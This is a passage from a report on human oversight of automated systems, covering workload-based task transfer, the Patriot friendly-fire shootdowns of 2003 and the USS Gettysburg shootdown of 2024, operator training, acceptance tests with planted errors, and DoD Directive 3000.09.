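A trigger based on falling performance will always be late. In the Dutch officer's scenario, signals came 72 seconds apart on average, so software that waited for three slow replies would typically take well over two minutes to react. In that time, an aircraft at 340 knots covers more than 13 nautical miles. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo estimate that performance measures are delayed by anything from tens of seconds to many minutes, and doubt that triggers based on them would be practical in real missions.

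A faster trigger can cause the opposite problem, in which work moves back and forth. Suppose the software takes 12 tracks whenever the operator's workload exceeds 80 per cent of the available time, and returns them when it drops below 75. With 34 tracks, the transfer cuts the workload from 113 per cent to 73. The software then returns the tracks, the workload goes back to 113, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the software has to calculate the workload that returning the tracks would produce. If the limit for that workload is 70 per cent, the software should keep the 12 tracks until the total falls to 21.

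Each change also takes the operator some effort. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three experiments with 120 participants in total and finds that workload stayed raised for a time after a task switched between manual and automatic control. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed earlier work and found that frequent changes are likely to disrupt operators, but they found no research on how long the software should wait between changes. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that weighs the operator's load against the effort of switching before it moves a task.

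A designer can make a rough version of that calculation by hand. Moving 12 tracks saves the patrol ship's operator 240 seconds of checks every 10 minutes but adds 36 seconds of supervision, for a net saving of about 20 seconds a minute. If reading the announcement and catching up afterwards take the operator 60 seconds in total, the transfer has to last about three minutes before it saves any time.

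The crew can set limits of this kind before the watch, in the working agreements that Arciszewski and colleagues propose. The patrol ship's agreement might say:

- The software may take up to 12 tracks, none of which behaves as if hostile.
- It announces the transfer when the operator's estimated share has been above 80 per cent for a minute, and goes ahead after 10 seconds unless the operator refuses.
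- It keeps the tracks for at least three minutes, unless the operator asks for them or one starts to behave suspiciously.
- It offers them back when the operator could handle every track within 70 per cent of the time.
- It never takes over a decision to use force.

The one-minute delay in the second rule prevents a brief peak from triggering a transfer, but it also means help arrives a minute later. A crew that expects fast attacks may want a shorter delay and accept some unnecessary transfers.

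### Handing tracks back

Returning twelve tracks at once would give the operator four minutes of checks. It would be better to return them three at a time, most urgent first, so that each batch takes a minute to check. Each track should come with a short note on what the software did to it and why.

Returning work to operators keeps them busy and can also help them notice when the automation fails. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants who had temporarily taken over engine monitoring from the automation were later about 66 per cent better at noticing when it failed. This was the only direct test of adaptive automation and failure detection that O'Hara and Higgins found, and the participants were not professional pilots. The result is still a reason to give the patrol ship's operator some tracks back in quiet periods, even if the software could keep them.

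Transferring a track also creates a risk that nobody will monitor it. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators are poor at following mode changes in automated systems and are often unaware of them. If the operator believes the software still has track 27, but the software has returned it, the track may go unwatched. If both act as if they have the track, the operator may call a boat on the radio while the software sends the camera elsewhere.

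To avoid such mix-ups, every track should have exactly one owner, shown next to it on the display. The software should keep a returned track until the operator accepts it. If the operator relabels a track that the software owns, the display should prompt the operator to choose who owns it from then on. Two or three fixed divisions of work that the crew has practised are also easier to remember and follow than a new one that the software chooses each time.

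### Predicting the next few minutes

If the software could predict a busy period, it could help the operator in time. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest projecting each track's course forward and counting how many will soon enter the operator's area. An aircraft approaching at 340 knots from 10 nautical miles outside the area gives nearly two minutes' warning, enough to reassign some routine tracks before it arrives. The method needs no sensors on the operator, but it cannot predict the arrival of a drone that the radar first detects inside the area.

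In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, Giolando and Adams (2026) tried to forecast workload from measurements of the operator. Sixty-four people supervised a simulated drone for 52.5 minutes while wearable sensors, an eye tracker and microphones recorded their heart rate, eye movements, speech and motion. Programs used these data to estimate seven components of workload, such as visual and cognitive load, and then to predict workload one, two and four minutes ahead.

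| How far ahead | History needed, using overall workload alone | History needed, using all seven components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 30 s | 30 s |
| 2 min | 4 min | 30 s |
| 4 min | 4 min | 4 min |

The table shows the shortest history that gave an acceptable forecast of overall workload, defined as a correlation above 0.5 with the reference values. Using all seven components made the two-minute forecast far more practical, because software that needs four minutes of history may still be using data from before the attack began.

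The forecasts were also more accurate than assuming that workload would stay the same. However, the reference values came from a computer model of the tasks, not from how the participants felt or performed. The load changed every 7.5 minutes in one of three fixed orders, much more regularly than it would during an attack at sea. The experiment did not test whether acting on the forecasts would have helped.

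Designers can also check the limits of an adaptive system before people use it. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) treat the level of automation as the set of actions the machine may take. Their method simulates a person's behaviour and reduces it to a model with a limited number of states. A program then searches for a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the modelled person does. If no such strategy exists, the designer can refine the model of the person or allow the machine more actions.

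On the patrol ship, the designer could check whether an unidentified aircraft could come within 10 nautical miles before anyone had looked at it, if the operator may take up to a minute to answer. If so, the agreement would have to let the software point the camera without waiting. So far, the researchers have demonstrated the method only on a simplified driving task and have not tried the step that refines the human model after a failure. The guarantee covers only the behaviour in the model, so it would not hold for an operator who had muted the announcements.

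## How operators failed to catch errors in two friendly-fire cases

An approval step or a veto protects people only if an operator notices that something is wrong. In Iraq in 2003 and over the Red Sea in 2024, American crews fired missiles at friendly aircraft. Parts of the official inquiry reports on both cases remain secret, but enough is public to ask what the sensors showed, how the software classified the aircraft, what the operators knew and how long they had.

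### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies the objects that its radar tracks and can engage them in two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves (management by consent), and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

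John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootings. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he reports that an engineer at the manufacturer told him the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, where the software is far more likely to misclassify a track.

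At first the Army told units not to use Patriot's automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not manage each step of such an engagement in time. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army left the war confident in the system. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

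### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, so the battery appeared to be under attack. The rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and its missile killed both crew members.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment would normally have helped. It sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and the correct reply marks the aircraft as friendly. According to the flyingpenguin blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, the Tornado's IFF had lost power without the crew knowing, and the newly arrived battery lacked full communications. A blog is weak evidence for these details, but they are consistent with Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), which reports that the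 inquiry found faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment. If the details are correct, the operators received no reply from the aircraft and could not easily ask anyone else about it.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says the operators had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the blog post gives about 60. The figures may differ because one starts when the radar detected the aircraft and the other when the software classified it. An operator can do little in 10 seconds except accept or reject the software's label, but a skilled operator with 60 seconds might compare the track's speed and height with those of a real missile.

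It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley writes that it was in automatic mode during the second shooting. If both accounts are right, a person approved the Tornado as a target.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This should have worked much like management by consent. On 2 April it failed, in a sequence that Hawley describes:

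1. Electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant them to prepare, not to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so any launcher that became ready was free to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
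4. The first available launcher fired.
5. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it.

The director had, in effect, approved the engagement without knowing it, and the pilot died. The person who gave the order understood "ready" to mean preparation, but in automatic mode it gave the system permission to fire. Designers can find such problems by checking what each control does in every mode, and they can make the display show that effect before anyone uses the control.

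Hawley's 2007 report gives a shorter account, in which the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In the 2017 account, the track was unrelated to the jet. Software that was better at telling aircraft from missiles might have helped in the 2007 account, but not in the 2017 one, because the track did not represent an aircraft.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that the evidence available after launch was enough to abort the missile. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had acted as the Army had trained them. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. For many ballistic missiles, getting authorisation takes longer than the time available to engage them, so in practice the order removed Patriot from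 combat.

### Hawley's explanation

Of the 11 engagements US Patriot units carried out in the campaign, nine were successful against ballistic missiles and two hit allied aircraft. That is an error rate of 18 per cent, although with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also excludes any false tracks that crews recognised and did not fire on, so it does not measure how often operators caught the system's mistakes.

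Hawley traces the two errors that operators missed to decisions made years earlier. Designers automated what they could and paid little attention to which tasks remained for the operators or whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix this, and the Army did not cover it in training. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

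Patriot crews practised fixed drills and learned to fire early and trust the system. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The reasoning applies even at level 5, where the system waits for approval. Suppose the software proposes 100 engagements and 5 of them are wrong. A crew that rejects 4 of those 5 allows one wrongful shot. A crew that approves everything allows all 5, the same result as at level 10, where the system acts without a human.

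Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992, 11 years before the shootings. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". This somewhat supports the explanation, but a general warning about overtrust would fit many accidents. An operational test a few years after the war provides better evidence. Patriot by then had new software intended to correct the problems of 2003, but Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire shootings were still too frequent under conditions like those in Iraq, and that the test crews' training had again been inadequate.

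It is unclear whether a better-trained crew would have saved the Tornado. Hawley studied how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, and left the step-by-step analysis of operators' actions to the boards of inquiry. If the operators had less than 10 seconds and no working IFF, skill may not have been enough. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, and thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. His later view implies that training alone cannot solve the problem, a more pessimistic conclusion than blaming poorly trained crews.

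According to Kahn and colleagues, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also did not blame only the crews. It cited a series of failures, "some human and some machine", including problems with Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements and more demanding training.

### The contrast with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both systems can identify tracks automatically and pick out threats for a person to engage. Both can also fire by themselves at targets that meet set conditions, unless a person intervenes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the main difference is how the two services use these functions.

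| | Patriot in the Army, 2003 | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred decision-maker | The system, with automatic engagement as the default | People, even when automatic functions are available |
| People involved in an engagement | Two in the battery's control van, under a battalion headquarters | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| What training emphasised | Drills and fast reactions | The crew's responsibility, and the possibility that equipment may fail |

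The difference between Aegis and Patriot crews may come from system design as well as culture. An Aegis crew can switch on separate rules for interrogating aircraft by IFF, identifying tracks and removing false tracks. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence it. Navy crews therefore had more ways to automate some tasks and do the rest themselves.

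Human control did not prevent the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, instead names automation bias as a primary cause. But automation bias is unlikely to explain at least the altitude error, because the crew members were not deferring to the system when they reported a descent while it showed a climb.

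A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might be faulty and advised crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, a Navy crew had to interpret contacts whose IFF replies it could not see.

### The USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It had an upgraded air-defence system and was the first ship of its class to go through a deep modernisation, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But the Navy's investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that it had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The cruiser also took no part in planning the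 air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on 21 December 2024.

The jets returned during an attack. The group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The timeline below combines the investigation's findings as reported by TWZ, Air Force Times and The Washington Times (2025). Link 16 is the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions.

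| When | What happened | What it meant for the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | Link 16 kept failing, and IFF showed old replies or none | Friendly aircraft might not appear as friendly |
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launched its strikes, but not every unit had received the air-defence briefing | The group lacked a shared plan for the returning jets |
| 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 was down | The ship lost a second way to recognise friendly aircraft |
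| During the attack | Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence | The captain was surprised, and called his superiors to voice concern |
| As the jets returned | A new watch took over in the combat information center | The new watch did not know that IFF was faulty |
| Until shortly before the shots | The ship reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, while a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar | The watch had less radar data on the approaching jets |
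| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The ship fired two missiles | The crew had taken the jets for cruise missiles |

The last time given is in UTC, so it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. Link 16 had come back more than two hours earlier, but the investigation also lists a fault in the messages that aircraft use to report their own position and identity over the network. The ship had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and observers aboard believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Both jets were still approaching the carrier to land, so they were flying towards it, as a missile would.

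The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second jet's crew considered ejecting, then accelerated and watched the other missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. The aircrew saw its motor burn out before it passed them and exploded in the water, but the Associated Press reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. If the ship did stop it, somebody aboard caught the second error in time. The battle watch captain on the carrier group's staff reacted more slowly, giving no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes even though someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

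### What a missing IFF reply is worth

A missing reply is good evidence of an enemy only if the equipment works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 friendly jets in the air for every missile. Working IFF fails to show a reply from 2 per cent of the jets, and missiles never reply. The odds that a contact without a reply is friendly are then

10 × 0.02 = 0.2 to 1,

which is a probability of about 17 per cent. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the odds become

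10 × 0.5 = 5 to 1,

or about 83 per cent. A watch that did not know about the fault would therefore draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same display.

The Gettysburg's watch also wrongly believed that all the jets had landed. If this belief led a crew to expect only one friendly jet for every 10 missiles, a contact with no IFF reply would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being friendly, even if the crew knew that IFF missed half of the replies. A fault warning might therefore not have been enough without a reliable count of the aircraft still in the air. A designer could show both beside any track that the crew is about to engage.

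### What the Navy's investigation found

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire on the jets "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They based this judgment on all the information available to him, including several signs that the aircraft were friendly. They also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team was unable to help him regain it.

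Equipment and training also contributed. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up, and persist, when they think a superior is making a mistake. Business Insider adds that fatigue may have played a role and that there was some confusion over whether the attack had ended. The Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships and told TWZ it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

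Commanders above the ship also shared the blame. The vice admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the carrier group's poor equipment and limited proficiency. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That was a demanding standard, because the two shots came within about a minute of each other and the group's staff first noticed signs of trouble during that minute.

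Time pressure explains less here than it does for the Tornado. Just after the shooting, Michigan Public (2024) noted that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. However, the investigation concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The captain could use information held on other ships only if someone passed it on.

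### How far automation explains the two cases

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's information. That is a form of automation bias, but it differs from the Patriot case, in which the software classified the false track as a missile and the automatic mode then fired at it. On the Gettysburg, people made the final identification from incomplete data because they believed that IFF and Link 16 were working.

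This weakens the contrast between the two services. The Navy left the decision to people, as Kahn and colleagues describe, but those people were still not sceptical enough of the data in front of them. The case does not show that the Army's approach is safer. A fair comparison would need to include the number of errors that each service's crews caught, which cannot be worked out from the shootings alone.

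The Gettysburg case also casts doubt on one remedy that the Army considered after 2003. Hawley's 2007 report describes a plan to move firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team, similar to the one in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. The Gettysburg already had such a team. A larger team can correct a captain only if at least one member knows the fact the captain is missing and insists on it.

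A commentator in Small Wars Journal treats the Tornado shootdown as a warning about artificial intelligence, in which a similar misclassification could lie hidden in training data. The analogy is reasonable, but it goes beyond the 2003 inquiries, which examined a different kind of software. Further friendly-fire shootdowns have occurred in the Iran war, including three F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026 and an F-16 that crashed on 4 December after another American aircraft fired on it. The F-16 incident is still under investigation, according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

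## Training operators and testing whether they can intervene

In both friendly-fire cases, someone had the power to stop the shot but may have lacked the information or time to do so. Anyone evaluating such a system therefore has to ask what an operator needs in order to intervene.

### Five conditions for control

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call human oversight meaningful when supervision is "actual and not theoretical". They add that decisions to fire must come from conscious problem solving, not from going along with the system's recommendation. Testers can't observe conscious problem solving directly, but they can check five conditions it depends on.

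| The operator has | What to check | How a system with an approval step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the display show the evidence and the condition of the sensors? | The screen asks for approval but does not show that the identification receiver has failed |
| Time | Can nearly all operators finish a proper check before the deadline? | A check takes 35 seconds and the missile arrives in 20, so the operator approves unread |
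| Competence | Can the operator tell a wrong proposal from a right one? | The operator knows which key approves, but not how a real missile's track would look |
| Authority | May the operator refuse without asking anyone? | Standing orders say to approve anything the software labels hostile |
| A working means | Does refusing change what the machine does? | The cancel key clears the message, but the launch continues |

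In every row, the log could record that a person was in charge of the decision. All five conditions also have to hold at the same time. If each held in 90 per cent of engagements, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59 per cent.

Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe so that Patriot crews no longer had to keep launchers on standby. The setting requires an operator to consent to each engagement, which gave crews a better means of control. But Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that design changes like this one kept creating a need for more training, because they changed how crews used the system.

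### What Patriot crews considered most harmful

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for the US Army to find out what that training should cover (*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, 2019). Fifteen were operators, averaging 2.9 years' experience on Patriot. Eight were trainers, averaging 13 years, and four were evaluators. The other two, also trainers, explained how an air battle runs.

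The researchers had taken eight problems from earlier studies and discussed them with staff at the Army's air defence school. Each soldier sorted eight cards, one for each problem, by how much harm the problem could do to a mission, and explained the order. The interviewers then asked how each problem arises, what it leads to and what training might prevent it. The table uses a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 8 (most harmful) and leaves out three of the 29 soldiers.

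| Problem | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 2–8 |
| Failing to combine critical information into situation awareness | 5.6 | 2–8 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 1–8 |
| Fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest | 4.8 | 1–8 |
| Not knowing which mode the system is in | 4.3 | 1–8 |
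| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 | 1–7 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 1–8 |
| One person managing both the system's settings and its fire control | 2.8 | 1–8 |

The top problem is partly that a soldier may know which setting to change after a certain message, but not how the change affects the rest of the system. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of this on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment.

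Most participants ranked automation bias as a low concern because their training had stressed its deadly consequences so heavily that they did not expect to accept a firing recommendation without question. Warrant officers, who specialise in the system, were more worried about it. Highly experienced soldiers said that operators may still rely too much on the system in other ways.

These are opinions about harm, and the study did not count how often crews made each mistake. Automation bias is especially hard to self-report, because an operator who trusts the machine too much will rarely notice. The low score could mean that the Army's warnings worked, or that crews are overconfident.

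The sorting method has limits too. One card has to come last even if all eight problems are serious, and the results cannot include a problem that wasn't on a card. The problems also overlap. An operator who doesn't understand the system can't recognise a bad recommendation and may accept it, and the interviews linked automation bias to this lack of knowledge. Opinions on automation bias varied more than on any other problem, and at least one soldier ranked it the most harmful. The ranking therefore supports teaching crews how the system works, but it doesn't justify spending less effort on automation bias.

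Drzymala and colleagues propose seven changes to training, none of which the study tested. Crews would learn why the system behaves as it does and trace the effects of an action several steps ahead. They would also study how their crew fits into the wider chain of command, where the facts behind situation awareness come from, and how to coordinate with one another. They would learn each other's jobs before deployment. Evaluators would have standard measures of supervisory skill to use alongside outcomes such as whether a friendly aircraft survived. This last proposal matters most for testing, because a crew that approves everything gets perfect outcomes as long as the software is right.

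### Practising by hand and with surprises

Hawley and colleagues argue for deliberate practice, in which an expert watches the trainee, explains each mistake and has the trainee try again. Much of the training they saw in air defence units was closer to free play, where crews ran through a scenario without close supervision.

They also ask whether operators should first learn on a less automated system. Someone who starts with manual equipment can move from simple situations to harder ones, but highly automated equipment may offer little between watching and an emergency. They leave the question open. It would be cheap to try on the patrol ship:

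1. The trainee points the camera by hand with 9 tracks, then with 19.
2. The software starts suggesting tracks, and the trainee explains each acceptance or refusal.
3. The coach plants some bad suggestions without saying when.
4. The software stops without warning while the trainee has 34 tracks.

The explanations in the second step let the coach catch a trainee who correctly refuses a track but for the wrong reason. After qualifying, the operator would repeat the first and last steps regularly, because the skills they train fade without use.

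Practice also has to cover abnormal situations. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agree, but warn that surprises soon become routine, and estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same people. If every exercise contains a false missile track like the one in 2003, crews learn to spot that fault and little else. On the patrol ship, the camera might freeze on an old image one week and the identification receiver might fail the next. In some weeks nothing should fail, or crews will learn to distrust everything.

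Crews still need to know in general where the automation is weak. Research that Hawley and colleagues cite found that people can manage imperfect automation if someone has warned them about the nature and source of its errors. In the same research, automation that was right less than 75 per cent of the time was worse than having no automation, but a weapon system would need to be right far more often than that.

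Long, dull watches are harder to practise. Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours, but seldom monitor the system for long periods before they deploy. A few exercises should therefore last a whole watch, with only one fault, which occurs near the end.

This training takes time, and in 2006 the Army allowed little. Hawley and colleagues estimated that a new officer could qualify for a Patriot crew in about eight months and an enlisted soldier in about nine. Israeli Patriot officers took at least 31 months and US air traffic controllers 28 to 40. They also cite research on expertise that puts the minimum for a complex job at 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Eight months looks short by comparison, but these figures don't establish how long is enough, because nobody compared how many machine errors the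 different groups caught. The Israeli and air traffic figures also include periods of ordinary work in the unit or control centre.

Hawley's team later worked with the air defence school to demonstrate deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results but gives no scores. The Army let units acquire the extra training equipment, but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Frequent transfers also made it hard to keep operators in one job long enough to become good at it.

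### An acceptance test, step by step

Hawley recommends testing a system together with its crew and the organisation around it, because testing the equipment alone is misleading. One Patriot test with soldiers led the Pentagon's testing director to conclude that the system needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Suppose the patrol ship's navy wants to shorten the queue of pending tracks. At present the software suggests a label and the operator enters one (level 4). The navy proposes that the software enter its own label after 40 seconds unless the operator changes it (level 6). A test of that proposal could run as follows:

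1. **Write the scenarios.** Some have a normal load of 19 tracks and others a peak load of 34. The crews have not seen any of them, and the kinds of track are equally difficult at both loads. The navy sets its pass marks now, before anyone has seen a result.
2. **Insert the errors.** The software gives some tracks the wrong label. In separate runs, a sensor fails silently, for example when the identification receiver stops showing replies but reports no fault. One silent fault can cause many wrong labels, so the testers score it as a single event.
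3. **Run the scenarios with ordinary crews.** They have the training they would have in service, and nobody tells them how many errors to expect or when.
4. **Measure the response.** For each error, the testers record whether the operator noticed it, how long the operator took to intervene, and whether the new label was right and took effect. They also count right labels that the operator wrongly changed.
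5. **Compare.** The same scenarios run once with the software's labels left alone and once with different operators labelling every track by hand.
6. **Decide.** The navy accepts the change, accepts it with limits, sends it back for redesign or rejects it.

In the fourth step, the testers have to replay each missed error with the operator immediately after the run, because an operator who spots an error but runs out of time looks the same in the log as one who saw nothing.

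### Eighteen of 20, and seven of 20

In this invented result, crews correct 18 of 20 planted errors in time at normal load and 7 of 20 at peak load.

With only twenty trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true rate are wide: about 68 to 99 per cent at normal load and 15 to 59 per cent at peak load. The drop itself is hard to doubt, because a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests if load made no difference.

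If the navy's pass mark is 90 per cent, the normal-load result of 18 out of 20 matches it exactly, but the true rate could easily be 75 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews catch at least 90 per cent, the navy would need 29 catches out of 29, or 59 out of 61.

These figures assume that each error is an independent trial. Errors that one crew faces are not fully independent, since a tired operator or a muted loudspeaker affects them all. If five crews face four errors each, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 errors carry about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones. Adding crews is therefore better than giving the same crew more errors.

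For the comparison in the fifth step, suppose that the scenarios at each load contain 200 tracks, including the 20 with planted errors, and that operators wrongly change 3 of the 180 correct labels at normal load and 9 at peak load. The last two rows estimate what would happen if the software made mistakes at a more realistic rate of 2 per cent and operators caught errors and spoiled correct labels at the same rates as in the test.

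| Wrong labels left among 200 tracks | Software alone | Operator alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load, 20 planted errors | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Peak load, 20 planted errors | 20 | 45 | 22 |
| Normal load, software wrong 2% of the time | 4 | 12 | 3.7 |
| Peak load, software wrong 2% of the time | 4 | 45 | 12.4 |

With planted errors, review at normal load removes three quarters of the mistakes. With a realistic error rate, it removes almost none, because there are few errors to catch and many correct labels that reviewers can change by mistake. At peak load, it triples the number of mistakes. A test that measures only the share of planted errors caught would not detect this.

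The table counts all mistakes equally, which understates the operator's value if the few errors caught include an airliner labelled hostile, while most of the spoiled labels only cause an extra look with the camera. The navy should weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does before deciding. It should also run some long scenarios with only one or two errors, because people who expect few errors may catch a smaller share of them.

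The right change depends on why each of the 13 errors got through at peak load. Suppose the replays show that operators did not notice six of them. The evidence may have been missing from the screen, which is a problem of information, or the operators may have lacked the skill to read it or been too busy to look. They noticed four more only after the 40 seconds had run out, which is a problem of time. In two cases the operator entered the right label but the software restored its own at the next radar update, so the means of correction did not work. In the last case the operator waited for the captain's permission, which is a problem of authority. More training would not help with at least the last three.

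The navy should reject the change at 34 tracks based on these results, even though it wanted help at that workload. It could test at 24 and 29 tracks to find where performance collapses, or let the software label only tracks where a mistake would do little harm. Any redesign needs a new test with new scenarios.

### What the US directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which did not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

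The text includes several of the five conditions. The display must give clear feedback on the system's status and show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and must test systems under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the system's design relies on a supervisor, that person must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies having enough time to intervene.

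The directive does not specify how many errors an operator should catch, at what workload, or how long a veto window should last. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, and US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. That is a fair reason not to set one pass mark for all weapons, but each programme could still set its own before testing begins.

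Senior officials must normally review and approve autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, before development and again before use. The review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, or supervised systems that engage materiel targets such as missiles to defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases. The requirements for testing, displays and training still apply to exempt systems. A weapon whose operator approves every suggested target without reading the evidence could still be classified as semi-autonomous and avoid the review.

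The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It would therefore not cover camera-pointing software on an unarmed patrol boat, even if another ship fired based on what the camera did or didn't show.

This text may change, because Just Security reported in July 2026 that a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That deadline passed by the end of October, so a designer working to the directive in December 2026 should first check for a newer version. Congress has also been considering the subject. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that in June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision addresses authority, which is only one of the five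 conditions and the easiest to write into law.

### What the EU article requires

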